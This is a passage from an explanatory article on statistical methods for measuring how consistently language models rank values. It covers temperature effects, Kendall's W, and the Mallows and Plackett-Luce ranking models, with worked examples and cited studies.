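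A constant bias can raise W. The study kept the order of the two options fixed, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, the emancipative or secular option came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would score high in every condition, and this bias would look like a stable value. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records don't give the sample size or the models tested.

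Whether a given W counts as high also depends on what it is compared with. According to Didenko and colleagues, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports values from 0.36 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.66, for nine models ranked on emotions and personality traits in five contexts. That study compared W with perfect agreement and concluded that the rankings were not stable across contexts, while Didenko and colleagues compared similar values with chance and took them as evidence that rankings largely survive. The spread of the models' scores also matters. In the first study the models typically differed by 0.3 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them, while in the second their average scores covered 29 points.

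### What temperature does to dispersion

How much repeated rankings disagree also depends on the temperature, T. A model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T) (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged.

In a choice between two tokens, this rule divides the log-odds by T. An option with a probability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. Setting T = 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, so the other option appears in about 1.2% of answers. Setting T = 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 3 to 1, so the other option appears in 25% of answers. The favoured option is the same in both cases. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that the entropy of models' choices of travel destination rose with temperature in all six settings tested.

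As T approaches 0, the probability of the favoured option approaches 1, so preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same answer every time. At T = 0, a model that barely favoured honesty over care could return HCFL twenty times, giving a W of 1 and a mean distance of 0. Identical answers at T = 0 are therefore no evidence that a model's values are stable.

Repeated answers at T = 0 also add little information. Didenko and colleagues collected 30 or 50 answers per scenario, and the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. Thousands of responses per model carried about as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones, or roughly one per scenario.

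In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can also shift the average. For example, suppose honesty's win rate over care at T = 1 is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across many wordings of a question, for an average of 2/3. At T = 0, every win rate above 1/2 becomes 1 and every lower one becomes 0. Three quarters of the win rates are above 1/2, so the average rises to 3/4.

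A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at T = 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering T from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini reversed its own judgements from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Reversals at T = 0 may show that two options are close, but their frequency depends on the server, so it doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers one option.

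### Long answers and reasoning

The rule that temperature doesn't change the favoured option holds for a single token, but a ranking takes several. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature at each token differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. At each step, a lower temperature favours the token whose continuations have the highest total probability, even if no single continuation is likely.

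Suppose that each value's name is one token and that a model gives five orders at T = 1: CHFL 40% of the time, HCFL 20%, HFCL 18%, HCLF 17% and CHLF 5%. The most common order puts care (C) first, but the three orders that put honesty (H) first make up 55% of answers.

| Temperature | CHFL | HCFL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 43% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At T = 0 the model always picks honesty first, then care, then fairness, a ranking it gave only a fifth of the time at T = 1. The lower temperature changed the most common ranking as well as how much the rankings varied.

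Something similar happens on questions with known answers. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for problems in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. On some questions, the model was always wrong at temperature 0 but often answered correctly at a slightly higher temperature.

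Reasoning before the answer makes the problem worse, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning. In the earlier example, 70% of the reasoning samples focused on deception and mostly led to honesty, while 30% focused on hurt feelings and mostly led to care. If the samples about deception began with ten different tokens, each with a probability of 7%, and those about hurt feelings all began with the same token, that token would be the most likely one at 30%. At T = 0 the model would then always start with hurt feelings and probably choose care, although it chooses honesty in about 70% of answers at T = 1.

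Small rounding differences also have more time to grow when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that differences in early tokens can lead reasoning models to produce different chains of thought even when they always pick the most likely token. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that temperature did not explain the variation between runs on reasoning tasks, which persisted at T = 0. The effect on final choices may still be small for some questions about values. When Didenko and colleagues switched reasoning on for five models, 90% to 97% of the choices stayed the same.

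## What does the Mallows model assume?

The mean distance of 1.0 shows how far the twenty answers lie from HCFL on average, but not how often each ranking should appear. The statistician C. L. Mallows published a model in 1957 that turns distance into probability. It has a central ranking π₀, which serves as the latent ordering, and a number θ that sets how tightly the answers cluster around it. The probability of a ranking π is

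P(π) = exp(−θ · d(π, π₀)) / Z(θ)

where d is the Kendall distance and Z(θ) is a normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Each extra disagreement with the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by exp(−θ), written φ. If φ is 0.5, a ranking with one disagreement is half as likely as the central ranking, and a ranking with two is a quarter as likely. At θ = 0, φ is 1 and all rankings are equally likely. Notation varies between papers, and *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) uses θ for the quantity called φ here. A published value of 0.2 therefore means close agreement if it is φ as defined here, but nearly random rankings if it is θ as defined here.

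Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, derives the model from independent pairwise comparisons. A hypothetical judge compares every pair of items and contradicts the central order with the same probability p each time. The judge reports the results if they form a ranking and starts again if they contain a cycle. The reported rankings then follow the Mallows model with φ = p/(1 − p). A language model need not work this way, but the derivation shows that the Mallows model assumes no pair is harder to judge than any other.

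### Building a ranking by insertion

Calculating Z(θ) directly requires summing a term for every possible ranking. Repeated insertion is a shortcut that builds a ranking one item at a time, in the central order. For HCFL, the ranking starts with honesty alone. Care can go below honesty, with weight 1, or above it, with weight φ. Fairness can go above none, one or two of the values already placed, with weights 1, φ and φ². Liberty can go above none, one, two or three, with weights 1, φ, φ² and φ³.

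Each of the 24 rankings results from exactly one series of insertions, and the number of jumps equals its distance from HCFL. Multiplying the totals for the three insertions therefore adds up the weights of all 24 rankings:

Z(θ) = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)(1 + φ + φ² + φ³)

At φ = 1 this is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the number of possible orderings of four items. Each additional item adds one bracket, so 140 items need only 139 brackets.

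By the same procedure, honesty's probabilities of placing first to fourth are proportional to 1, φ, φ² and φ³, so each place is φ times as likely as the one above it. For items in the middle of the order, *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) proves an upper limit on the chance of a large displacement. This limit also falls with each extra place of displacement, by being multiplied by φ.

### Why the best centre is the Kemeny ranking

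If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of their separate probabilities. For N answers this is

exp(−θ × total distance) / Z(θ)^N

Z(θ) is the same for every central ranking, because every ranking has the same number of rankings at each distance from it. So for any θ above 0, the data are most probable when the central ranking is the Kemeny ranking, the one with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings.

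In the twenty-ranking example, the next best order, CHFL, has eight more disagreements than HCFL. With the same θ for both orders, the data are therefore φ⁸ times as probable under CHFL as under HCFL.

Mallows also proposed a version that replaces Kendall distance with the sum of squared differences in rank. Sorting the items by mean rank minimises that sum across the observed rankings, so the best centre under this version is the Borda ranking. Choosing between Kemeny and Borda therefore means choosing between two assumptions about how errors arise.

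### Fitting the twenty rankings

With HCFL as the centre, only θ remains to be estimated. The best estimate makes the model's expected distance equal to the observed mean, 1.0. To calculate the expected distance, we add the average number of jumps in the three insertions:

φ/(1 + φ) + (φ + 2φ²)/(1 + φ + φ²) + (φ + 2φ² + 3φ³)/(1 + φ + φ² + φ³)

This equation has no convenient algebraic solution, so we solve it by trial and error. A φ of 0.25 gives 0.80, which is too low, and 0.35 gives 1.14, which is too high. A φ of 0.308 gives 1.00, so θ = −ln 0.308 = 1.18.

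The normalising constant is then 1.308 × 1.403 × 1.432 = 2.63. HCFL has a probability of 1/2.63 = 0.38, compared with an observed share of 0.35. The full reversal, LFCH, has a probability of 0.308⁶/2.63, or about 0.0003, but it occurred once in twenty answers.

The next table compares the observed answers with the numbers the model predicts, first for all twenty answers and then for the nineteen other than LFCH.

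| Distance from HCFL | Possible rankings | Observed | Expected among 20 (θ = 1.18) | Expected among 19 (θ = 1.47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Dropping LFCH leaves the centre unchanged but lowers the mean distance to 14/19 = 0.74 and raises θ to 1.47. The predicted share of HCFL rises to 0.49, while its observed share is only 7/19 = 0.37. The close match between the predicted 0.38 and the observed 0.35 was therefore partly a coincidence, because the one reversed answer had lowered θ. The other nineteen answers contain more single swaps and fewer exact copies of HCFL than the model predicts, although gaps this large can easily arise by chance in so few answers.

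### The reversed answer

Under the fitted model, the chance of seeing LFCH at least once in twenty answers is about 1 in 150. The table also has no rankings at distances 3, 4 or 5, which we would expect to see much more often than LFCH if LFCH were an extreme case of ordinary noise.

One possible cause is that the language model reads the scale backwards. Marden distinguishes between numbering the items in a ranking and listing them in order. Suppose the imaginary researcher asked for numbers from 1 to 4, with 1 as the most important. A language model that favoured HCFL but treated 4 as the most important would write honesty 4, care 3, fairness 2 and liberty 1, which the researcher would record as LFCH. If the researcher asked for a list instead, a model that put the least important value first would produce the same reversal.

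The researcher could check for this by reading any explanation that came with the answer, or by asking for names under the headings "most important" and "least important". If the explanation supported ranking honesty first, the answer would be a recording error and could be corrected to HCFL. Without such evidence, deleting LFCH only because it fits badly would make the language model look more consistent than it was, so it is safer to report θ both with and without it.

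### Every neighbouring pair is equally easy to confuse

The main restriction of the Mallows model is that the probability of ranking one value above another depends only on how many places apart they are in the central order. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, a paper on fine-tuning language models with human preferences, give the formula. If x is s places above y in the centre, the probability that an answer puts x above y is

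(s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s+1)) − s/(1 − φ^s)

For neighbours this simplifies to 1/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.308, the formula fits the example well:

| Places apart | Predicted win rate | Observed win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The restriction matters more when some neighbours are nearly tied and others are far apart. The two earlier sets each combine ten answers of HCFL with ten of another ordering, CHFL in one and HCLF in the other. Both have a mean distance of 0.5, which gives θ = 1.84, so the model predicts that each neighbouring pair will be reversed in about 14% of answers. In each set, one pair is reversed in half the answers and the other two are never reversed.

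Kendall distance also counts every reversed pair equally, whether the two items are neighbours or at opposite ends of the list. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) estimates the distance measure from the data through an extra parameter, α. A larger α makes a low-ranked item less likely to beat a top one. The estimated α was about 1.09 for basketball rankings and 0.44 for football rankings, so large upsets were relatively more likely in football. Since the best distance measure differed between the two sports, it may also differ between lists of values.

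### A separate spread for each position

Fligner and Verducci's generalised Mallows model (1986) gives each position in the central order its own θ. For each value, we count how many of the values below it in the central order appear above it in an answer. Meilă and colleagues show that these counts can be computed directly from the table of pairwise results. Over the twenty answers, the averages are 9/20 = 0.45 for honesty, 6/20 = 0.30 for care and 5/20 = 0.25 for fairness, which add up to the mean distance of 1.0.

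Solving a separate equation for each average gives θ = 1.10 for honesty, 1.34 for care and 1.10 for fairness, all close to the shared value of 1.18. The two extra parameters raise the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the data's probability under the model, only from −42.9 to −42.7, so a single shared θ is adequate here.

The extra parameters help much more when the answers disagree only about the bottom of the list. With ten answers of HCFL and ten of HCLF, the generalised model can fix honesty and care in place and set θ to 0 for fairness, which reproduces the data exactly. With ten of HCFL and ten of CHFL, where the answers disagree about the top, the model fits less well because the probabilities for honesty must still fall by a constant factor from each place to the next. It puts honesty first in 65% of answers instead of 50%, and it gives honesty some chance of coming third or last,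 though it never does in the data.

Both versions use only the pairwise table, which doesn't record which judgements occurred together in the same answer. Two sets of answers with identical tables therefore get identical fits, even if one set came from a single noisy ordering and the other from two orderings.

### Uncertainty about the centre

The Kemeny ranking is a single best estimate, with no indication of how close the alternatives are. Bayesian fitting gives a probability to every possible centre. It starts with a prior probability for each order and each value of θ, then updates these according to how well they predict the answers. With only 24 orders, we can do the calculation directly. If all the orders and all values of θ start equally likely, HCFL ends up with a probability above 99.9%.

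That figure is only as reliable as the Mallows model's assumptions. HCFL and CHFL differ only in whether honesty or care comes first, and honesty won that comparison 14–6. The model assumes that the preference between each neighbouring pair of values is equally clear, so it can't represent a near-tie between honesty and care alongside clear preferences elsewhere. The calculation therefore compares only a clear preference for honesty with an equally clear preference for care.

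Longer lists have too many orders to check, so software draws a large sample of plausible centres. *BayesMallows* (2019), which describes a package for the statistical language R, includes an example in which people compared pairs of beaches. The program discarded its first 2,000 draws and kept the next 100,000. One beach ranked in the top two in all 100,000, so its estimated probability of being in the top two was 1.

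*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) describes a way to turn such probabilities into one order, called the cumulative probability consensus. The item most likely to rank first takes first place. The remaining item most likely to rank first or second takes second place, and so on. For a list of values, the probabilities behind each place are often more useful than the order itself, because they might show that the first two places are settled while the next five are not.

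### Comparing lists of different lengths

The same θ means different things for lists of different lengths, so it doesn't work as a general score for consistency. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) shows that, at a fixed θ, the expected number of disagreements grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, while the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. The share of pairs that an answer reverses therefore shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer.

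| Number of values | Expected disagreements at θ = 1.18 | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 20 | 8.1 | 4% |
| 140 | 61.5 | 0.6% |

A list of twenty values would have 17% of its pairs reversed if θ were about 0.40. A researcher who found θ = 1.18 for four values and 0.40 for twenty might conclude that the language model was much less consistent on the longer list, even though the share of reversed pairs was the same.

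Boehmer and colleagues checked which pattern real rankings follow, using media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and stages of the Tour de France. In all three, a measure similar to the share of reversed pairs stayed roughly constant when the number of items changed, so the fitted parameter φ had to change. For Spotify charts, φ was around 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 with 160.

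They also describe an imaginary survey in which people rank 5 conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones. The estimate of φ is 0.5 for the conventional advertisements and 0.9 for the provocative ones, which gives expected shares of reversed pairs of 25% and 35%. These shares differ much less than the φ values do, so a company that compared only the φ values might wrongly conclude that opinions on the provocative advertisements are far more divided.

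They recommend dividing the expected distance by the distance for random rankings. For the twenty answers this is 1.0/3.0, or 0.33, on a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means random ones. The ordinary θ can still be suitable if the extra items all belong at the bottom of the list, because the insertion procedure shows that adding them does not affect the order of the items above. But extra values are more likely to fall between existing ones, as "candour" might fall near honesty, and they would make the neighbours harder to tell apart, so I would use the normalised figure for lists of values.

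### Stable centres and unstable ones

Sana and colleagues fitted a Mallows model to the 15,000 rankings in which GPT-5.2 compared five models' replies. They scored all 120 possible central orderings, then estimated the spread. They tested the result with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the original rankings, with replacement, and refitting the Mallows model. The central ordering was the same in all 1,000 resamples. In a similar test with smaller models, it was the same in 94% of resamples.

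They report the spread as φ = 0.219, but this must be θ. The top model's mean rank was 2.54, close to the 2.57 expected if θ = 0.219 and far from the 1.28 expected if φ = 0.219. The corresponding φ is about 0.80, at which a typical ranking orders 41% of pairs differently from the centre, compared with 50% for a random ranking. So the centre was very stable even though individual rankings agreed with it only weakly.

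Most of that spread came from differences between the questions. When GPT-5.2 ranked replies to the same question five times, two of its rankings disagreed on about 11% of pairs on average. The bootstrap resampled individual rankings as if they were independent, which overstates the certainty when five of them share a question. A separate bootstrap that resampled whole questions put the third model's win rate over the fourth between 0.506 and 0.534, so their order probably still holds.

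The centre can be very unstable when there are few rankings and each covers only part of the list. Hao and Austerweil (2025), in *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, wanted to combine the orders in which different diseases affect the body into one order for patients with several diseases. With only two to four partial rankings, the Mallows centres they estimated from the same data varied greatly from run to run, with a Kendall's W of about 0.1. The Bradley-Terry model, which calculates win rates from a strength given to each item, had a W above 0.9, so they took the centre from Bradley-Terry and set θ by hand.

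These experiments were preliminary, and agreement between runs doesn't show that the Bradley-Terry order was correct. With so few partial rankings, many orders are probably almost equally plausible, and a program that samples among them can return a different one each time. The same could happen if researchers split a long list of values into short prompts and collected only a few answers to each.

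## What does the Plackett-Luce model assume?

The Mallows model gives a ranking a probability based on its distance from a central order. The Plackett-Luce model instead describes how a ranking could be built from repeated choices. Each item has a positive number called its worth. An imaginary chooser picks the first item with probability proportional to its worth, takes it off the list, and picks the next item from the rest by the same rule until none remain. If w is an item's worth, the probability of HCFL is

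w_H/(w_H + w_C + w_F + w_L) × w_C/(w_C + w_F + w_L) × w_F/(w_F + w_L)

Multiplying every worth by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking probabilities, so researchers usually scale the worths to add up to 1. The latent ordering runs from the highest worth to the lowest, and it is also the most probable ranking. Unlike the Mallows model, Plackett-Luce lets each neighbouring pair have its own win rate, so honesty and care can be nearly tied while liberty has a much lower worth.

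### Luce's choice axiom

The Plackett-Luce model assumes the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another are the same whatever other items are available. If honesty is twice as likely as care to be chosen from a list of four values, it must also be twice as likely when they are the only two options.

With two items, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that honesty beats care is

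w_H / (w_H + w_C)

Hunter (2004) proves in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that the same formula gives the chance that honesty ranks above care, wherever the two appear in a longer ranking. A researcher can therefore estimate worths from full rankings, pairwise choices, or lists of different lengths.

The formula also means that odds multiply, so the odds of honesty over fairness must equal the odds of honesty over care times the odds of care over fairness. In the twenty-ranking example, the predicted odds are 14/6 × 15/5 = 7 and the observed odds are 18/2 = 9, which is close for so few rankings.

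The model cannot represent a majority cycle. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that its win rates always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is the condition under which Borda, Copeland and Kemeny agree.

### Fitting the twenty rankings

No simple formula gives the worths that make a set of rankings most probable, but Hunter's minorisation-maximisation algorithm finds them by repeated updates. At each step it replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current worths and lies below it everywhere else. Maximising the simpler function can't lower the true likelihood, and it leads to a short rule:

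new worth = (answers in which the item was not last) ÷ (sum of 1/total worth on offer, over every choice in which the item was available)

Suppose all four worths start at 0.25. Honesty was not last in 19 answers. It was available for the first choice in all 20 answers, when the total worth on offer was 1. It was still available for the second choice in 7 answers, when the total was 0.75, and for the third in 1 answer, when the total was 0.5. Its new worth is

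19 / (20/1 + 7/0.75 + 1/0.5) = 19/31.33 = 0.606

The same rule gives 0.400 for care, 0.212 for fairness and 0.060 for liberty. Scaled to sum to 1, the worths are 0.47, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.05. A second update gives 0.55, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.03, and further updates converge to about 0.63, 0.28, 0.07 and 0.02.

HCFL then has a probability of 0.63 × 0.28/0.37 × 0.07/0.09 = 0.37, compared with an observed share of 0.35. The predicted win rates are also close to the observed ones.

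| Pair | Observed win rate | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Care over fairness | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Fairness over liberty | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Honesty over fairness | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Care over liberty | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Honesty over liberty | 0.95 | 0.97 |

A common shortcut is to break each ranking into its six pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. Here it gives almost the same worths (0.63, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.02). But Fang and colleagues note that pairs from one ranking may depend on each other, so treating them as 120 separate observations would overstate the evidence. For data collected as pairwise comparisons, *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives another simple update that converges faster than the traditional one.

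### The same model as noisy utilities

The Plackett-Luce model is also a random utility model, meaning each choice goes to the item with the highest noisy utility at that moment. Each item has a latent utility equal to the logarithm of its worth, and the ranking sorts the items by this utility plus independent random noise. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Yellott proved this in 1977, according to Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*. Thurstonian models use Gaussian noise instead.

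*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) connects the Gumbel version to language models. It shows that drawing a token at temperature T is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, multiplied by T, to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. When a choice takes one token, the scores serve as utilities and the temperature sets the amount of noise.

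Worths measured at different temperatures are not comparable, because halving the temperature squares the odds. If each value's name were one token with a fixed score, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise honesty's win rate over care from 0.69 to 0.84.

### How a language model writes a list

A language model that lists values from best to worst also makes one choice after another, but token sampling matches the Plackett-Luce model only for a single choice from a single text. Any set of probabilities for one choice can be written as worths. The Plackett-Luce model makes the much stronger assumption that the same worths apply at every later choice.

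The made-up model in the first section chose honesty first with probability 0.6, then care with 0.75, then fairness with 0.8. Worths of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 reproduce those numbers. They also imply that if care comes first, honesty comes next with probability 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. But a language model calculates that probability from a text that begins with "care", and the result could be 0.5 or 0.99. It could also change with the order in which the prompt lists the values.

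Earlier items affect later choices in some settings. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes 140,000 product choices by 12 models, with cues that emphasised either quality or price. Cues attached to earlier items shifted choices on a later, neutral question. Larger models were not reliably less affected, and reasoning sometimes increased the effect.

*Prism-1* (2026) discusses methods that give the same answer regardless of the order of the options but still violate Luce's axiom. The model reads all the options before choosing, so the odds between any two can still depend on which others are in the set.

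A language model that reasons before answering may also decide the whole order while reasoning and then copy it out. The written list then does not record a series of separate choices.

### Testing the axiom

We can use existing rankings to roughly test whether the odds between two items change once a third has been placed. In the twenty-ranking example, care came first five times and fairness once, so the odds of care over fairness were 5 to 1 when all four values were available. In the 13 answers with honesty first, care came next ten times and fairness three times, or about 3.3 to 1. The fitted worths imply 4 to 1 in both cases. The data are consistent with the axiom, but the counts are so small that one more answer with fairness first would have cut the 5 to 1 odds to 2.5 to 1.

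A stronger test compares the language model's choices with and without a third item in the prompt. The researcher asks which of honesty and care is more important, then asks for the most important of honesty, care and fairness. If the Plackett-Luce model is right, the odds of choosing honesty over care should be about 2.3 to 1 both times. It would take about 350 answers naming honesty or care for each prompt to reliably detect a fall in honesty's share of those answers from 0.70 to 0.60.

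With full rankings, a researcher can instead delete fairness from the answers and compare the result with rankings from a prompt that omits it. Li and colleagues call a model context-independent if both procedures give the same distribution, a condition they note is weaker than Luce's axiom. Models with independent Gaussian noise meet this condition without satisfying the axiom, so a set of rankings can pass the test without following the Plackett-Luce model.

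In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) provide a design that researchers could adapt. They tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each option on a list, mostly with questions about what a customer's message was asking for. For each message, they took the right answer and its strongest rival, asked about those two in both orders, then added a third option and asked again in all six orders. They measured how much the log-odds between the original two changed when the third was added.

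Jev's answers vary even when the question is identical, which makes any change look larger than it is. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every version twice and calculated

(change in log-odds)² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

where n₂ and n₃ are the differences between repeat runs with two and three options. If the runs differ only by independent noise, this averages zero when the added option has no effect. A study of values could apply the same formula to win rates from two separate batches of answers.

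Every type of added option shifted the odds. The typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 on the log scale, enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. It also grew with the number of options, reaching about 1 when there were 255. Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two other systems:

- **Separate scoring:** Kev-4B scores each option without seeing the others. The typical shift was only 0.01 to 0.03, as the axiom predicts.
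- **All options in the prompt:** A small Qwen model read the full list before its probabilities were measured. One added option typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three.

The second system is closer to a language model ranking values from a list, so its result is the more relevant warning. But it was a small model without chat training, and the questions had correct answers.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, where there was no correct answer. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference was more stable than its strength, and the models' choices changed only when the original two were nearly tied. If the same is true of values, the order of the worths may be reliable even when their numbers depend on which other values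 are listed.

The odds can change because the items influence each other, or because the answers come from several orderings, each with its own worths.

### Near-duplicate values

Luce's axiom is least plausible when two items mean almost the same thing. The standard example is travellers choosing between a car and a red bus. Adding a blue bus should mainly draw travellers from the red bus, but the axiom implies that it draws the same proportion from the car.

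Lists of values can easily contain such pairs. The fitted worths give honesty a 69% chance of being chosen over care. If we add "kindness" with the same worth as care, honesty's chance falls to 53%. A model that treated kindness as another name for care would still choose honesty 69% of the time.

Rajput and colleagues tested this by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while the axiom predicted about 0.49. The paraphrase took most of its probability from the original wording, but the two did not end up with equal probabilities. Merging near-synonyms before fitting the model is therefore safer, as is checking whether adding a near-synonym changes the worths of unrelated values.

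### Items that always come last

The best-fitting worths do not always exist. If liberty came last in every answer, lowering its worth would always make the data more probable, so the algorithm would keep lowering it towards zero without ever reaching a best value.

Hunter gives the exact condition, which goes back to Ford in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must rank above some item in the other at least once. The twenty rankings meet this condition, but smaller samples often will not. For example, if an item comes last 75% of the time, about a quarter of five-answer samples will place it last in every answer, which violates the condition.

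In Hunter's example from the 2002 NASCAR season, four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to remove them before fitting the Plackett-Luce model. Removing a value that a language model consistently ranks last would discard one of the clearest results.

The condition can also fail when no single item always comes last. With ten answers of HCFL and ten of CHLF, fairness and liberty each come last in half the answers, but honesty and care always rank above both. As the gap between the two pairs' scores grows, the fit keeps improving and the predicted win rates get closer to the observed ones.

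The usual remedy is a prior, which pulls the worths away from zero. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) shows how to add one to Hunter's approach. For example, if honesty beats liberty in all twenty answers, a prior equivalent to one imaginary win for each value makes the odds 21 to 1, while half a win for each makes them 41 to 1.

Honesty ranks first under both priors, but the size of its lead depends mostly on the prior. Researchers who report worths for near-certain preferences should therefore say which prior they used and whether a different prior changes the results.

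### Small changes in near-certain preferences

Even when the estimate exists, very lopsided preferences can make the model's predictions unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that when some probabilities are close to 0 or 1, small changes in them can greatly change the model's other predictions.

The problem arises because the model multiplies odds. Suppose a researcher compares honesty with fairness and fairness with care, but never honesty with care. Fairness beats care in 2 of 100 answers. If honesty beats fairness in 98 of 100, the predicted win rate of honesty over care is 0.50. If honesty beats fairness in 99, the prediction rises to 0.67. If it wins all 100, the odds have no finite estimate.

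Xu and Kankanhalli use a similar example in which the known probability is 0.9801 or 0.9999. Their formula gives predictions of 0.50 and 0.995, although they report the second as 0.96.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They set the first animal to be preferred to the second in 99% of examples comparing the two, varied the preference between the second and third, and never compared the first with the third. Relatively small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preference on an untrained pair from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps did not occur where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the model or difficulties in training may be the cause.

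They recommend longer rankings because they prove that the sensitive region is smaller for rankings of three or more items than for pairs. The two regions are not quite comparable, since one concerns the probability of a single pair and the other the probability of a whole ranking. A simpler reason to use full rankings is that each one compares every pair directly, so we don't have to infer any pair's win rate from two extreme win rates.

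### Ranking from the bottom up

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the chooser ranks values from most to least important. Someone could instead start with the least important value and work up. *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings* (2018) describes an extended model, proposed by Mollica and Tardella, in which the chooser can fill the positions in any order. The top-down and bottom-up models are special cases.

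The versions are different models, and their numbers mean different things. According to *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (2020), an item's number is proportional to its chance of taking whichever position is filled first. The bottom-up version fills the last position first, so an item with a high number is likely to come last.

Fitting the bottom-up version to the twenty rankings gives weights of 0.70 for liberty, 0.22 for fairness, 0.06 for care and 0.03 for honesty. The latent ordering is still HCFL, but some predictions change. The top-down model predicts that liberty comes last in 76% of answers, and the bottom-up model predicts 70%. The observed share is 75%.

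The response format suggests which version to try. A list that starts with the most important value fits the top-down version, and one that starts with the least important fits the bottom-up version. If the language model instead writes a number beside each value in the order the prompt lists them, neither version describes how it produced the answer.

### VALUEFLOW

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) uses the Plackett-Luce model to score how strongly a text supports or opposes a value such as benevolence. It fits utilities to language models' comparisons of texts, then converts the utilities to scores from −10 to 10. Each value has its own scale, so the scores cannot show whether a model puts benevolence above security.

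Kim and colleagues first compared this method with asking models for a score directly, using 10,000 texts for each value.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts that some models scored positive and others negative | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranks higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

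Ranking did better on every measure. Part of the improvement in stability probably comes from combining many comparisons into each score and rescaling the results. The closer agreement with human labels is harder to explain that way, because rescaling does not change which text ranks higher.

Kim and colleagues chose the Plackett-Luce family because they wanted a smooth scale rather than a strict order. When comparisons form a cycle, the model gives the texts similar scores, which they regard as an advantage. With value orderings, this can hide an important cycle. In the earlier example of ABC, BCA and CAB, all three values would get the same worth, and the model would predict an even split for every pair.

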